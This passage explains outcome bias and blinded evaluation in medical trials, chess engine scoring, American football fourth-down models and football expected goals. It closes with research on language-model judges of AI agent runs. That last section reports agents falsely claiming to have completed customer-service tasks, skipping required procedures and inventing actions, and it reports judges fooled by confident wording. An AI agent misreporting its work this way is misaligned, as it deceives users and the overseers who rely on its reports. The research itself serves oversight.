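The two assessors also often used different methods. In many trials the unblinded assessor examined the patient while the blinded one looked at photographs or video. A photograph may not show a real improvement, so an unblinded assessor who saw the improvement in person would look biased. In the 2013 review, the average exaggeration was 0.30 standard deviations when the methods differed and 0.09 when they were the same. The confidence intervals overlap, and Hróbjartsson and colleagues didn't think this had clearly affected their result, but part of the 0.23 may come from the difference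 in methods rather than from bias.

Researchers who have reviewed both kinds of evidence generally trust comparisons within trials more than comparisons between trials. *The impact of blinding on trial results* concludes with moderate certainty, based on yes-or-no outcomes within the same trials, that trials with unblinded assessors probably overestimate benefits. Its comparisons between trials also suggested overestimation, but with low certainty.

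Comparisons between separate trials do sometimes find a difference between blinded and unblinded ones. Hróbjartsson and colleagues cite a review of strength training for older adults in which 54 trials with unblinded assessors found an average benefit of 0.88 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 in 19 trials with blinded assessors. For drug side effects, *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* reports a ratio of odds ratios of 0.68 for trials with unblinded patients, though that result concerns the blinding of patients rather than assessors.

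Comparisons within trials are better evidence than comparisons between trials on whether knowing the treatment can bias an assessor, because they come much closer to changing only what the assessor knows. MetaBLIND is still a good reason not to assume that every unblinded trial exaggerates its odds ratio by 36%. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using their average to correct the result of a particular trial, because the size and even the direction of the bias vary so much.

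### Adjudication committees

Large trials often can't send a blinded assessor to every patient. A trial of a heart drug may involve thousands of people at hundreds of hospitals, where local doctors report suspected heart attacks and strokes. The organisers can collect the test results and notes for each report, remove any mention of the treatment, and send them to a central adjudication committee, which decides whether each event meets the trial's definition.

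A committee that sees only reported events can reject false reports, but it can't find events that nobody reported. Suppose a drug has no effect, and 100 patients in each group have a heart attack. Local doctors who believe in the drug miss 20 in the drug group and five in the control group. The committee correctly confirms all the reports it receives, so the drug appears to have reduced heart attacks from 95 to 80.

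Many committees check only the events that doctors report. This is a serious weakness because the unblinded assessors in the 2012 review mostly erred by recording too few failures. To find missed events, a committee would also have to examine records from patients whose doctors had reported nothing. Hróbjartsson and colleagues left committees out of their review partly for this reason. Many committee members also know what the local doctor decided, so their judgments aren't independent.

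The evidence that committees change results is weak. Hróbjartsson and colleagues cite a study of ten large cardiovascular trials in which blinded adjudication made little difference. Diagnosing a heart attack or stroke usually takes less judgment than rating wrinkles or the severity of angina. And if the local doctors don't know which treatment each patient received either, a committee may make the diagnoses more consistent but has little observer bias to remove.

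Cancer trials are a better test because many of them are open-label, meaning that doctors and patients know the treatment. Local doctors read scans to judge whether a tumour has shrunk or grown, and blinded central reviewers may read the same scans. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* describes earlier comparisons of these readings. Two found no apparent difference between local and central readings in how long patients lived without their cancer getting worse. Three looked at how many patients' tumours shrank. One of these found that local doctors overestimated the response by 17.5%, and the other two found no evidence of overestimation.

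A committee might also help by requiring several people to agree on a rating, even if they know the treatment. The only trial in the 2012 review whose unblinded assessors worked by consensus showed no observer bias, with a ratio of 1.06. One trial is not enough to show that consensus can replace blinding, and a group whose members all favour the new treatment could agree on the wrong rating.

### When blinding matters most

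Observer bias can occur only when an outcome leaves room for judgment and the assessor expects or wants a particular result. A surgeon who is enthusiastic about a treatment might overestimate how well a wound has healed, but is unlikely to misrecord whether the patient died.

The evidence suggests but does not establish that unblinded assessors exaggerate effects more when outcomes are more subjective. In the 2012 review, the average ratio was 0.55 for clearly subjective outcomes and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones. In the 2013 review, the exaggeration was 0.29 standard deviations for clearly subjective outcomes and 0.04 for the others. But neither the two reviews nor the update found a statistically significant relationship between subjectivity and bias. The trials were poorly suited to testing for one, because almost all had fairly subjective outcomes and none had a clearly objective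 one.

Hróbjartsson and colleagues blanked out the passages of each trial report that compared the two assessors, so that the people scoring how subjective the outcome was would not see them. Otherwise, the scorers might have called an outcome subjective because they knew the trial had found a large bias.

It is harder to show that an assessor's stake in the result matters. In the wrinkle trial with the largest bias, the doctor who gave the injections also did the unblinded rating. That doctor found a benefit of 1.57 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 from blinded ratings of photographs. But treating doctors also did the unblinded ratings in two other wrinkle trials, and their results were almost the same as the blinded ones.

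The reviewers also scored how involved each unblinded assessor was in the trial, but the scores didn't predict the bias. But involvement is a crude measure of what someone hopes to find, since a doctor can run a trial without caring which treatment works better. The ratio of 0.57 for industry-funded trials in the updated review is more suggestive. The eye infection trials also suggest that bias depends on what assessors expect, since the bias in those trials favoured the older method of giving the drug.

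A researcher doesn't need to know the exact size of the bias to decide whether to blind assessors. Where the person who gave a treatment would otherwise judge a subjective outcome, adding a blinded second assessor, or taking photographs for one to judge, costs little compared with the rest of the trial. Yet Hróbjartsson and colleagues cite surveys in which 90% of trials in orthopaedic trauma and 74% of trials of strength training had unblinded assessors. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* describes a similar problem in general medical journals.

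To save money, some trials have a blinded assessor check only a sample of the patients. This is a poor substitute for blinded assessment of every patient, because a few misjudged patients are enough to change a trial's result. If the bias comes from misjudging 3% of patients, a random sample of 30 will contain about one of them, and nobody could tell it from an ordinary disagreement between assessors.

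## Chess engines and expected-value models in sport

In chess and some other sports, a computer can judge a decision in place of a blinded reviewer. It calculates how good each option was in the situation the player or coach faced, then compares the chosen option with the best one. The calculation doesn't use what happened next, so the outcome doesn't have to be hidden as it does in a blinded review.

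Scoring decisions with a program also avoids the disagreement found in medical reviews, because two people who run the same program with the same settings will get nearly the same score. But if the program is wrong, both scores will be wrong.

### Centipawn loss and win probability

A chess engine is a program that evaluates positions by searching through the moves that could follow. Engines usually give the evaluation in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so +100 means a player's position is about as good as being a pawn ahead. A move's centipawn loss is the evaluation after the best available move minus the evaluation after the move played. The best move has a loss of zero, and no move can have a negative loss because, as the chess website Lichess explains, a player who has a strong move available was already in a good position.

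Suppose a player in an equal position leaves a knight where the opponent can take it for free. A knight is worth about three pawns, so the evaluation falls from 0 to −300, a loss of 300 centipawns. Lichess converts evaluations into win percentages with a formula equivalent to this one:

Win% = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

Before the mistake: 100 / (1 + e^0) = 50%

After the mistake: 100 / (1 + e^1.105) ≈ 24.9%

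The move lowered the player's estimated chance of winning by 25 percentage points. That figure stays the same even if the opponent overlooks the knight and loses the game.

If the player had been winning easily, at +1000, the same mistake would have lowered the win percentage only from 97.5% to 92.9%. This is why Lichess prefers win percentages to centipawns for explaining games to people. Lichess also converts each drop into an accuracy score, which would be about 31% for the first mistake and 81% for the second.

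The conversion depends on who is playing. Lichess bases its curve on games between players rated 2300, who are much stronger than most amateurs. A one-pawn advantage gives them a win percentage of 59%, with draws in effect counting as half a win. But according to the forum post *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, the documentation for Stockfish, the engine Lichess uses, equates a one-pawn advantage with winning half the time and drawing nearly all the other games, which would be about 75% on the same scale. Stronger players waste fewer advantages, which may explain part of the gap.

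So the score depends on the results of many earlier games, but not on the result of the game under review. This is much less of a problem than outcome bias, because one lucky win hardly changes a curve based on thousands of games. The curve can still be wrong for players much weaker or stronger than the ones whose games it was based on.

### Rating players by their moves

In their 2006 paper *Computers choose*, Guid and Bratko compared world chess champions from different eras, many of whom never played each other. They used the engine Crafty to analyse games from world championship matches and measured how far, on average, each champion's moves fell short of Crafty's choices. José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, had the smallest average shortfall.

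Crafty had a lower rating than many of the champions, as Guid, Perez and Bratko later acknowledged, so when it disagreed with a champion, the champion may have been right. This would matter less for a ranking if Crafty misjudged every champion's moves equally often, but it might evaluate some styles of play more accurately than others. *Chess Performance Benchmarking* points out that the method measures the difference between a player and an engine rather than the player's errors. If programmers had tuned an engine on one champion's games, it would tend to favour that champion.

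In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011), Regan and Haworth extended the approach beyond world champions. Guid and Bratko had considered only the move played and the move the engine rated best, but Regan and Haworth also used the engine's evaluations of other moves the player could have made. Those other moves matter because choosing the second-best move is a small error if five moves are almost equally good, but may be a large one if only one move works.

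Regan and Haworth found that the quality of players' moves rose smoothly with their Elo ratings, which chess organisations calculate from game results. This is a useful check, because a measure of decision quality unrelated to winning would be suspect. They also found little or no "rating inflation", meaning that players with a given rating chose moves of about the same quality over the years. Results alone couldn't have shown this, since they only compare players with their opponents at the time.

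Judging moves also provides much more data. Regan (2012) points out that a professional might play only 50 games in a year, but make 1,500 important decisions in them. These decisions aren't fully independent, because a player who is tired or ill may make several bad moves in the same game. But 1,500 scored moves should still provide much more information about a player than 50 wins, draws and losses.

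### Hard positions and unplayable moves

An engine's evaluation is an estimate, and two moves with different evaluations may lead to the same result. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, avoided this problem by using a tablebase, which lists the result of perfect play from every position with up to six pieces on the board. They counted a move as a blunder only if it made that result worse, for example by turning a certain win into a draw. Programmers compute the tablebase from the rules of chess, so this standard doesn't depend on past games.

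The researchers collected 24.6 million decisions from amateur games on a free internet server and 880,000 from international tournaments. They tried to predict blunders in a sample of amateur moves, half of which were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. An algorithm using only the share of legal moves that were blunders was right 73% of the time. Accuracy was 55% using only the players' ratings and 53% using only the time the player had left.

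The difficulty of the position predicted blunders much better than the player's skill did. Elite players rated 2700 blundered more often when 90% of the possible moves were blunders than amateurs rated 1200 did when 30% were. Skill still mattered. When Anderson and colleagues compared moves from the same position, ratings alone predicted blunders with 62% accuracy.

Average error is therefore a poor way to compare people who face different decisions. A player who seeks out complicated positions will make more mistakes than an equally good player who prefers calm ones, which offer fewer chances for gross errors. Guid and Bratko adjusted their comparison for this. A hospital would have to make a similar adjustment before comparing a surgeon who takes the hardest cases with one who takes routine ones.

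The engine's best move may also be a bad choice for a human because the moves that must follow it are too hard to find. Suppose a player can choose between a sharp move that the engine evaluates at 0 and a quiet one at −50 centipawns. The sharp move keeps the game equal only if the player then finds five difficult moves in a row, and any slip loses. A player who finds each of them 90% of the time will find all five only 59% of the time (0.9^5). The sharp move then has a win percentage of about 0.59 × 50% ≈ 30%, compared with 45% for the quiet move. The quiet move is the better decision, but it would still count as a loss of 50 centipawns.

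Some evidence suggests that this happens in real games. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) reports that the results of human games from positions engines rate as equal are reproducibly skewed. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) compared players with an engine of about their own strength and found that departing from the engine's choices could lead to better performance.

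Even a tablebase doesn't distinguish between two moves that both lead to a draw with perfect play, though a good player will choose the one that gives the opponent far more chances to go wrong. Anderson and colleagues mention this possibility but count both moves as equally correct. An analyst could instead score each move by how well people of similar strength do after playing it. That would be fairer to human players, but the score would depend more on past results and less on the rules of chess.

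### Scoring a fourth-down decision

In American football, a team has four attempts, called downs, to advance the ball ten yards. On fourth down, the coach can have the team punt, kicking the ball away so that the opponents start further back. If the team is close enough, it can try to kick a field goal, worth three points. It can also "go for it" and try to gain the remaining yards. If that fails, the opponents take over where the play ended.

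Suppose a coach goes for it on fourth down, with a 55% chance of success. The team will have a 62% chance of winning the game if the attempt succeeds and a 41% chance if it fails, while a punt would give it a 50% chance.

Going for it: 0.55 × 0.62 + 0.45 × 0.41 = 0.341 + 0.1845 = 0.5255

Value of the decision: 0.5255 − 0.50 = +0.0255

The attempt then fails, and the team's chance of winning is 0.09 lower than it would have been after a punt. The decision was still worth +0.0255, though commentators may well call it a mistake. The other −0.1155 comes from the failure of the play, through bad luck or poor execution. If the attempt had succeeded, the value of the decision would have been the same, and the success of the play would have added another 0.0945.

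The coach was right to go for it if the chance of success was above 43%, where the two options are equal: (0.50 − 0.41) / (0.62 − 0.41) ≈ 0.43. An analyst could therefore have overestimated that chance by ten percentage points and still have recommended the right choice. The other estimates leave less room for error. If the true value of a punt were 0.53 instead of 0.50, punting would have been better.

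*Analytics, have some humility* (Brill, Yurko and Wyner, 2023) describes how analysts estimate an American football team's chance of winning. They fit a statistical model to past games, using the score, the time left, the position of the ball and other facts. They use separate models for how often teams succeed on fourth down, how often kickers make field goals and how far punts travel.

Earlier analysts, including David Romer in an influential 2006 paper, used expected points instead of win probability. The two measures can lead to different choices late in a game. A team that is four points behind with a few seconds left gains nothing from an easy field goal, even though it is worth nearly three expected points. *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for their Investigation* (2023) notes that Romer considered only the first quarter of each game to avoid this problem.

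### How uncertain the estimates are

Brill and colleagues had data on 229,635 first-down plays from only 4,101 games. Every play in a game shares the same final result, so the dataset contains much less information than 229,635 independent plays would. In an earlier simulation, the researchers had found that it was equivalent to about half that many.

They used bootstrapping to see how much this mattered. They drew games at random from the dataset, with repeats, to create 101 versions of it, and fitted a new set of models to each. If the same decision comes out best under nearly all 101 sets of models, that result probably doesn't depend on a few unusual games.

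In a 2023 game, the New England Patriots were four points behind in the third quarter and needed three yards on fourth down. Ben Baldwin, an analyst who posts recommendations online, estimated that going for it would raise their chance of winning by 3.6 percentage points compared with kicking a field goal, and called this a strong recommendation. Brill and colleagues put the gain at 1.1 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from −4 to 5. Going for it was the better choice in only 56% of the bootstrapped versions of their model, which is very little evidence for criticising the coach's decision to kick.

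Across all fourth downs from 2018 to 2022, the researchers were confident about 48% of decisions, meaning that at least 83% of the bootstrapped versions agreed. They classed 27% as uncertain because fewer than 67% of the versions agreed. The estimated advantage of the best choice was below one percentage point in 44% of cases and below four in 87%. Some recommendations with gains close to the 2.55 percentage points in the example above were solid, and others were not.

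A larger estimated advantage isn't always more certain. For one Chicago Bears decision, the models rated a field goal 4.2 points better than going for it, but 40% of the bootstrapped versions rated going for it higher. For a Baltimore Ravens decision, the models put a punt ahead by only 1.3 points, yet the researchers were confident in the recommendation.

Brill and colleagues conclude that analysts shouldn't penalise coaches for decisions where the better choice is uncertain. In the cases where the researchers were confident, coaches had made the right choice 91% of the time when they should have kicked, but only 49% of the time when they should have gone for it. This supports the old complaint that coaches are too cautious.

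The true uncertainty is larger than bootstrapping suggests, because bootstrapping shows only how much the estimates depend on which games are in the dataset. It can't account for information missing from all of them. For example, public data record the distance a team needs in whole yards, while the coach can see whether it is a yard or an inch. According to *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics*, Michael Lopez found that coaches were too cautious, but that earlier studies may have exaggerated their caution because of this rounding.

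The models also don't account for which play the coach has in mind. The Philadelphia Eagles have a short-yardage play, the "tush push", that succeeds much more often than the league's average attempt, so a model based on the average will undervalue going for it. A coach who seems to have made a mistake may have known something the model didn't include, like the physician who saw that a patient looked frail but never wrote it down.

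### Whether coaches changed their decisions

Brill and colleagues report that NFL teams have gone for it on fourth down more often over time, and that their success rate hasn't fallen. If coaches had already been using all their good opportunities, we would expect the extra attempts to fail more often. But teams may have added attempts mainly when they needed very few yards, which would have kept the success rate high.

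Analysts had been recommending this increase and probably deserve some of the credit for it. But there was no comparison group of teams without the models, and coaches may also have copied successful rivals. A coach's agreement with a model doesn't show that he used it. The coaches who agreed most often with Brill's confident recommendations included John Harbaugh, whose team was known for using analytics, and Ron Rivera and Pat Shurmur, who had more traditional reputations.

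Widespread adoption would also make the models less accurate. They estimate a team's chance of winning from games in which most coaches were cautious. If opponents go for it on fourth down more often, the value of a punt will change, and analysts will need to refit their models to newer games.

Coaches still respond to results in other decisions. Van Ours (2025), in *For What It's Worth*, cites a study of professional basketball in which coaches were more likely to change their line-up after a loss than after a win, even when the loss was so narrow that it was almost no evidence of how well the team had played. Other researchers later found the same pattern in women's basketball, college basketball and the NFL.

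### Expected goals

Association football has few goals, so luck has a large effect on results. Analysts try to reduce this effect with expected goals (xG). The xG of a shot is the probability that an average player would score from it, estimated from thousands of earlier shots. It depends on the distance and angle to the goal, whether the player used their foot or head, and the kind of pass and attack that led to the shot. Three shots with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 add up to 0.9 expected goals, whether or not any of them went in.

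Van Ours converts a match's expected goals into expected points. He assumes that each team's goals follow a Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of scoring exactly k goals:

P(k) = xG^k × e^(−xG) / k!

A team with 2.0 expected goals to its opponent's 1.0 will win 61% of such matches, draw 21% and lose 18%. A win earns three points and a draw one, so the team's expected points are 3 × 0.61 + 0.21 ≈ 2.0. If it loses, it gets no points in the league table, but its expected points are still 2.0.

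In *Dealing With Randomness in Match Outcomes*, Brechot and Flepp (2020) proposed that clubs use expected goals alongside results when assessing a team. They designed a chart that compares each team's league position with its position in a table based on expected goals. A club that is 15th in the league but seventh on expected goals has probably been unlucky and should hesitate before sacking its coach.

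Brechot and Flepp found that expected goals predict a team's future performance more accurately than its recent results do. This counts against the claim in The Conversation's *A brief history of statistics in soccer* (2022) that actual goals remain the only truly reliable indicator of how good a team is. Goals still contain some information that expected goals leave out, because a team with excellent strikers will, through skill, score more than an average team would from the same chances.

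Expected goals are also further from outcome-blind evaluation than fourth-down models. A fourth-down model scores a particular decision, whereas expected goals measure the good chances a team created and allowed, which result from many decisions. They remove the luck in whether a shot went in, but not in whether a defender slipped beforehand. They can also depend on the score, because a team that takes an early lead may stop attacking and finish with fewer expected goals than its opponent.

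### Sacking the manager

Clubs have had access to expected goals for years. In *One xG model to rule them all?*, Bajons and Harringer describe them as a standard part of television broadcasts and name Mikel Arteta and Arne Slot among the managers who use them. It is less clear whether clubs use expected goals to judge managers.

Van Ours studied 264 in-season manager replacements in the top English, French, German, Italian and Spanish leagues between 2017/18 and 2024/25. In all five leagues, managers who had won fewer points in the last three matches were more likely to be replaced, even after accounting for expected points and for how the team's results over the season compared with bookmakers' forecasts. Recent expected points made a clear difference only in Germany.

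In 223 of the 264 cases (84%), the team had won no more points in its last three matches than its expected goals warranted. If clubs had judged managers only by expected goals, about half of the managers they replaced should have been lucky in those matches and half unlucky. Clubs therefore seem to have sacked managers partly for bad luck.

This doesn't quite prove a mistake, because relegation to a lower league depends on points, and van Ours suggests that boards answer to people who don't judge a team by its expected goals. Replacing an unlucky manager may be the easiest way to satisfy them, even if it doesn't improve the team.

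Jedelhauser, Flepp and colleagues (2024), in *Outcome Bias Under Pressure*, measured luck by counting injured players on the opposing teams. Managers have little control over their opponents' injuries before a match, so clubs shouldn't blame them for facing a run of fully fit teams. Yet opponents' injuries significantly affected dismissals. The finding supports van Ours's interpretation without relying on expected goals.

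Evidence from the Netherlands is more encouraging. In *Dust in the Wind*, Van Ours (2026) examined 31 replacements over seven seasons and found that disappointing expected goals mattered as much as disappointing results. The clubs may have looked at the statistics, or just watched the matches and seen that the team was playing badly.

Expected goals could help clubs make better decisions about dismissing coaches. Flepp and Franck (2021), in *The Performance Effects of Wise and Unwise Managerial Dismissals*, separated dismissals that followed poor play from those that followed bad luck. Teams that replaced their coach after poor play later performed better than similar teams that kept theirs. After bad luck, teams recovered whether or not they replaced the coach. In the Dutch study, clubs improved no more after replacing their manager than after equally disappointing spells in which they kept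 him. But that study covered only 31 replacements, so it could easily have missed a benefit that followed only some of them.

### What a field needs before it can use this method

Regan and Haworth think their approach could work in other fields where each option has a well-defined value that people find hard to see. To calculate that value, an analyst needs a record of the situation and the options at the time of the decision, and a goal that everyone accepts. Chess players and football coaches are trying to win, but a patient may care about pain, independence and the risk of dying as well as how long they live.

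The analyst also needs to know the likely results of each option. In simple chess endings, the rules are enough to work these out. Elsewhere, the estimates must come from many similar cases, including some where people chose the other option. Such cases can be scarce even in sport. NFL teams have gone for it on fourth down so rarely that Brill and colleagues also used data from third downs to estimate the chance of success.

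Medicine has more data but a harder problem, because surgeons tend to operate on patients who seem likely to survive. Comparing patients who had an operation with those who didn't may therefore make the operation look safer than it is. Randomised trials avoid this bias, but their results are averages for broad groups of patients.

The heart case from Baron and Hershey's experiment is simple enough to score. The man is 55 and would be expected to live to 65 without the operation. If the 8% who die in surgery die at 55 and the survivors live to 70 on average, operating gives an average lifespan of 0.92 × 70 + 0.08 × 55 = 68.8 years. The decision to operate is therefore worth an average of 3.8 extra years of life, plus any relief from pain, whether this patient lives or dies.

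A real physician rarely has such exact numbers, and a social worker deciding whether to report a child's injury has even less information. Where no such model exists, some researchers have used language models as judges.

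## Language-model judges that read agent runs with the result removed

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by using tools, such as a database search or a payment service. Unlike chess moves, its choices rarely have a known value, so developers often have a second language model judge its work. The judge may read the whole record of the agent's run, called a trajectory, which contains the user's request, the agent's reasoning, each tool call, what each tool returned and the agent's final message.

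Developers use these verdicts both to catch mistakes and to train other models. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) gave an agent 3,000 tasks on websites, had Gemini 3 Pro judge the runs, and trained a smaller model on the 2,322 that passed. The judge read the full run, the task and a hint about the expected result, such as the name of a file that should now exist. The hint helps the judge recognise a successful run, but it can't show whether the agent succeeded through good choices or luck.

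### Whether the task succeeded and whether the decision was sound

Suppose an agent has to export a company's sales data and can use either of two tools. A log shows that one works 90% of the time and the other 60%. The agent picks the more reliable tool and the tool returns an error, but the agent tells the user that the export is complete.

The task failed, but the choice of tool was sound. A judge deciding whether the task succeeded needs the error message and would do better without the agent's false claim. If the judge is instead deciding whether the agent chose well, it needs the log and would do better without the error message. Removing the agent's claim is therefore a different kind of blinding from removing the true result, and only the latter makes the evaluation outcome-blind.

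The file may also show the true result outside the error message, in test results, a complaint from the user, or the reward, which is the score a benchmark gives the run, often by comparing the final state of a database with the correct one. As with a medical record, what to remove depends on the decision under review. If a programming agent ran its tests, saw them pass and then submitted its code, the judge needs those test results because the agent knew them when it submitted, but doesn't need the results of tests the benchmark ran afterwards.

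*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) argues against scoring an AI system's decisions by their outcomes unless strong assumptions hold, for example that the system has the right incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities.

Agents often succeed at a task without following good procedure. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) cites a study by Cao and colleagues in which between 27% and 78% of the runs that a customer-service benchmark had counted as successes broke a required procedure.

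### Removing the agent's claim of success

Advani studied how often agents falsely claim to have completed tasks, using a benchmark of simulated customer service. Agents from eight model families failed 1,730 of 9,876 runs. In 616 of those failures (36%), the agent claimed in its last message to have done something it had not, which Advani calls false success. False success made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check whether the problem had gone away. The telecom tasks may have differed in other ways too.

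Five language models then judged whether the agent had completed the task in 295 of the runs. They read each run in full and also with the final message removed, so that it ended at the last tool result. This hid the agent's claim but not whatever the tools had shown of the true result. In other versions, the judges read the full run with a checklist of things to verify or an instruction to go through it turn by turn.

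Advani scored the judges by AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Judge | Full run | Final message removed | Full run, checklist | Full run, turn by turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.494 | 0.458 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.576 | 0.590 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.538 | 0.500 |
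| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.517 | 0.535 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.522 | 0.513 |
| Average | 0.529 | 0.560 | 0.529 | 0.519 |

Removing the final message raised the scores of four of the five judges, and on average it helped more than either instruction. But the gains are small and could be due to chance, and even Sonnet's score of 0.640 is poor. The scores are based on about 200 runs, because the other runs were failures that the agent had admitted, so each score has a margin of error of about 0.08. Even if removing the message made no difference, at least four of the five judges would improve about 19% of the time.

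Three of the judges did badly even though Advani gave them the benchmark's own specification, including the list of actions the agent should have taken, and the best score was 0.632. But all five judges date from 2024 or 2025, so newer models may do better.

A simple classifier trained on labelled runs scored about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. Advani also reports that the classifier would catch 72% of false successes by flagging 10% of runs for human review, while Sonnet would catch 13%. This comparison seems unfair to Sonnet. The published precision figures imply that about 7% of the runs the classifier judged were false successes, compared with about 45% of the runs Sonnet judged. If 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge can catch only 22% of them by flagging 10% of runs. The gap in AUROC doesn't depend on the share of false successes, and it still favours the classifier.

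### Why confident language misled the judges

Advani attributes the judges' errors mainly to the agents' wording. Three of the judges scored runs 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completion, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the agent used phrases such as "has been processed" than when it admitted failure or handed the customer to a human.

It is usually reasonable for a judge to trust an agent's confident claim of success. The agents completed 8,146 of the 9,876 tasks, so if every successful run ended with such a claim, about 93% of the confident claims would be true. But a judge that relies on the claim will be wrong about every failed run that confidently claims success, and those are the runs it needs to catch.

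The gap in scores doesn't prove that wording was the cause, because agents that claim success may also have done more of the work than agents that give up. In a small experiment that isolates the wording better, GPT-4o rewrote honest final messages from failed runs to confidently claim success, and left the tool calls unchanged. GPT-4o and Sonnet, acting as judges, each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 such runs (24%), so wording can change a verdict.

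This may be why removing the final message helped so little. Agents also make claims earlier in a run, and the remaining text contains other clues to whether the run succeeded. In a stricter version, Advani removed everything the agent had written, leaving only the user's requests, the tool calls and the tool results. The average score was 0.545, slightly lower than when only the final message was removed.

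Advani also tested judges on the AppWorld benchmark, where agents send no closing message, and the best AUROC was 0.54. All 200 runs had failed, with the agent reporting success in half of them and failure in the other half, so a judge that correctly and confidently called every run a failure would score 0.5. The result is therefore little evidence of whether judges can recognise failure.

### A judge that sees only the reply

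A judge can also seem to detect errors that it has no way of seeing. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, showed this with a simulated customer-support desk that handles refunds. A script produced runs with no mistakes. A program then inserted one fault into a run and replayed it, so Mohammadi knew what was wrong with each faulty run and had an otherwise identical clean run to compare it with. The final set had 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six kinds of fault.

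Four kinds of fault left the agent's reply unchanged, such as issuing the correct refund without first checking that the customer was eligible. A judge that read only the customer's request and the agent's reply couldn't notice these faults. Yet Qwen2.5 14B, a small open model, flagged 34% to 76% of the runs that contained them, depending on the kind of fault.

To find out how much of this was real detection, Mohammadi used paired discrimination:

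Paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their matching clean runs flagged

The reply-only judge flagged 13 of the 17 clean runs that ended in a full refund. If the agent skips the eligibility check in those 17 runs, the judge reads the same text and flags the same 13. It seems to catch 76% of the faults, but its paired discrimination is 0.76 − 0.76 = 0. Paired discrimination was zero for all four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged. When Mohammadi ran the same prompt on a newer version of the software that runs the model, the share of these faults that the judge flagged fell to 20–26%, and paired discrimination was still zero.

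Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, was a more extreme case. It read every step of each run and flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including 99% of the faulty ones and every clean one, so its paired discrimination was also about zero.

Mohammadi then varied the Qwen model's input and task. The table gives the model's paired discrimination on the 200 faults that left the reply unchanged.

| What the judge saw | Asked to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
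|---|---|---|
| Request and reply only | 0 | about 0 |
| Every step | 0.69 | 1.00 |

The model needed to see the steps to find the faults. When it saw them and had to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults and none of the matching clean runs. When it saw them but had to judge only the reply, it flagged all 100 refunds that the agent had issued for the wrong amount or without the eligibility check. It flagged only 32 of the 50 runs in which the agent had looked up the policy for an invented product, and six of the 50 in which the agent had looked up the order again instead of reading the policy. It may have been reasonable not to flag the last two kinds of fault, since they didn't make the reply any worse.

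This is relevant to outcome bias because many of the faults did no harm. If a customer was entitled to a refund anyway, skipping the eligibility check was a poor decision with a good result. The step-checking judge caught every such case, even though it could see that the run had ended well. But it could compare each step with a written procedure, like a doctor using explicit criteria. A good result would have more influence if the judge had to assess whether a choice was reasonable without such a procedure.

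The step-checking judge was much worse at checking the reply. In 50 runs, the program added one of four invented sentences to the end. The judge flagged an apology that offered a voucher all eight times it appeared, but flagged the other three sentences in only one of 42 runs. In one case, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the run, and the judge approved it with a stated confidence of 0.92.

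The perfect score on the hidden faults probably won't carry over to real agents. Mohammadi tested only two small models, and each artificial fault changed a single step of a scripted run. When the Qwen model did the support-desk work itself, automatic checks found a fault in 13 of its 60 runs, and in all 13 it had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged only six of these runs, while the reply-only judge flagged 11. But the reply-only judge also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that had passed the checks, compared with only four for the step-checking judge.

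Both judges received the result, so neither was outcome-blind. The reply-only judge received the announced result without the decisions, the reverse of what outcome-blind evaluation needs. The step-checking judge received both the decisions and the result.

### Hiding information and telling a model to ignore it

A hospital reviewer who has read about a death can't forget it, but a developer can start a fresh copy of a language model that has never seen the result. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, used this to compare hiding information from a model with telling the model to ignore it. They hid a person's race and gender in one experiment and the user's side of a dispute in another, but they didn't hide the outcome of a decision.

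In the race and gender experiment, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether to approve someone's loan. The researchers wrote 65 cases, each in eight versions that changed only the person's race and gender, plus a blinded version that mentioned neither. They measured how far each model's answer was from its answer to the blinded version. The distances below are differences in the logarithm of the odds of a "yes", so a difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and zero means the model answered as it would have if blinded.

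| Instruction to a model that has seen race and gender | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Use only a rewritten case without them | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones. Asking a model to imagine that it didn't know the information moved them furthest, although this is the instruction most like asking a reviewer to judge a decision as if the result were unknown. The instructions partly reduced the models' tendency to favour some groups over others, but they also changed how readily the models said yes to everyone. Some of the added difference may come from the extra wording itself, since the blinded cases contained no such instruction.

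Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for sending a question to a fresh copy of themselves. When a model sent the copy a properly blinded case, it mostly followed the copy's answer. Its answers were then closer to the blinded ones than they had been with no instruction, and they no longer significantly favoured any group.

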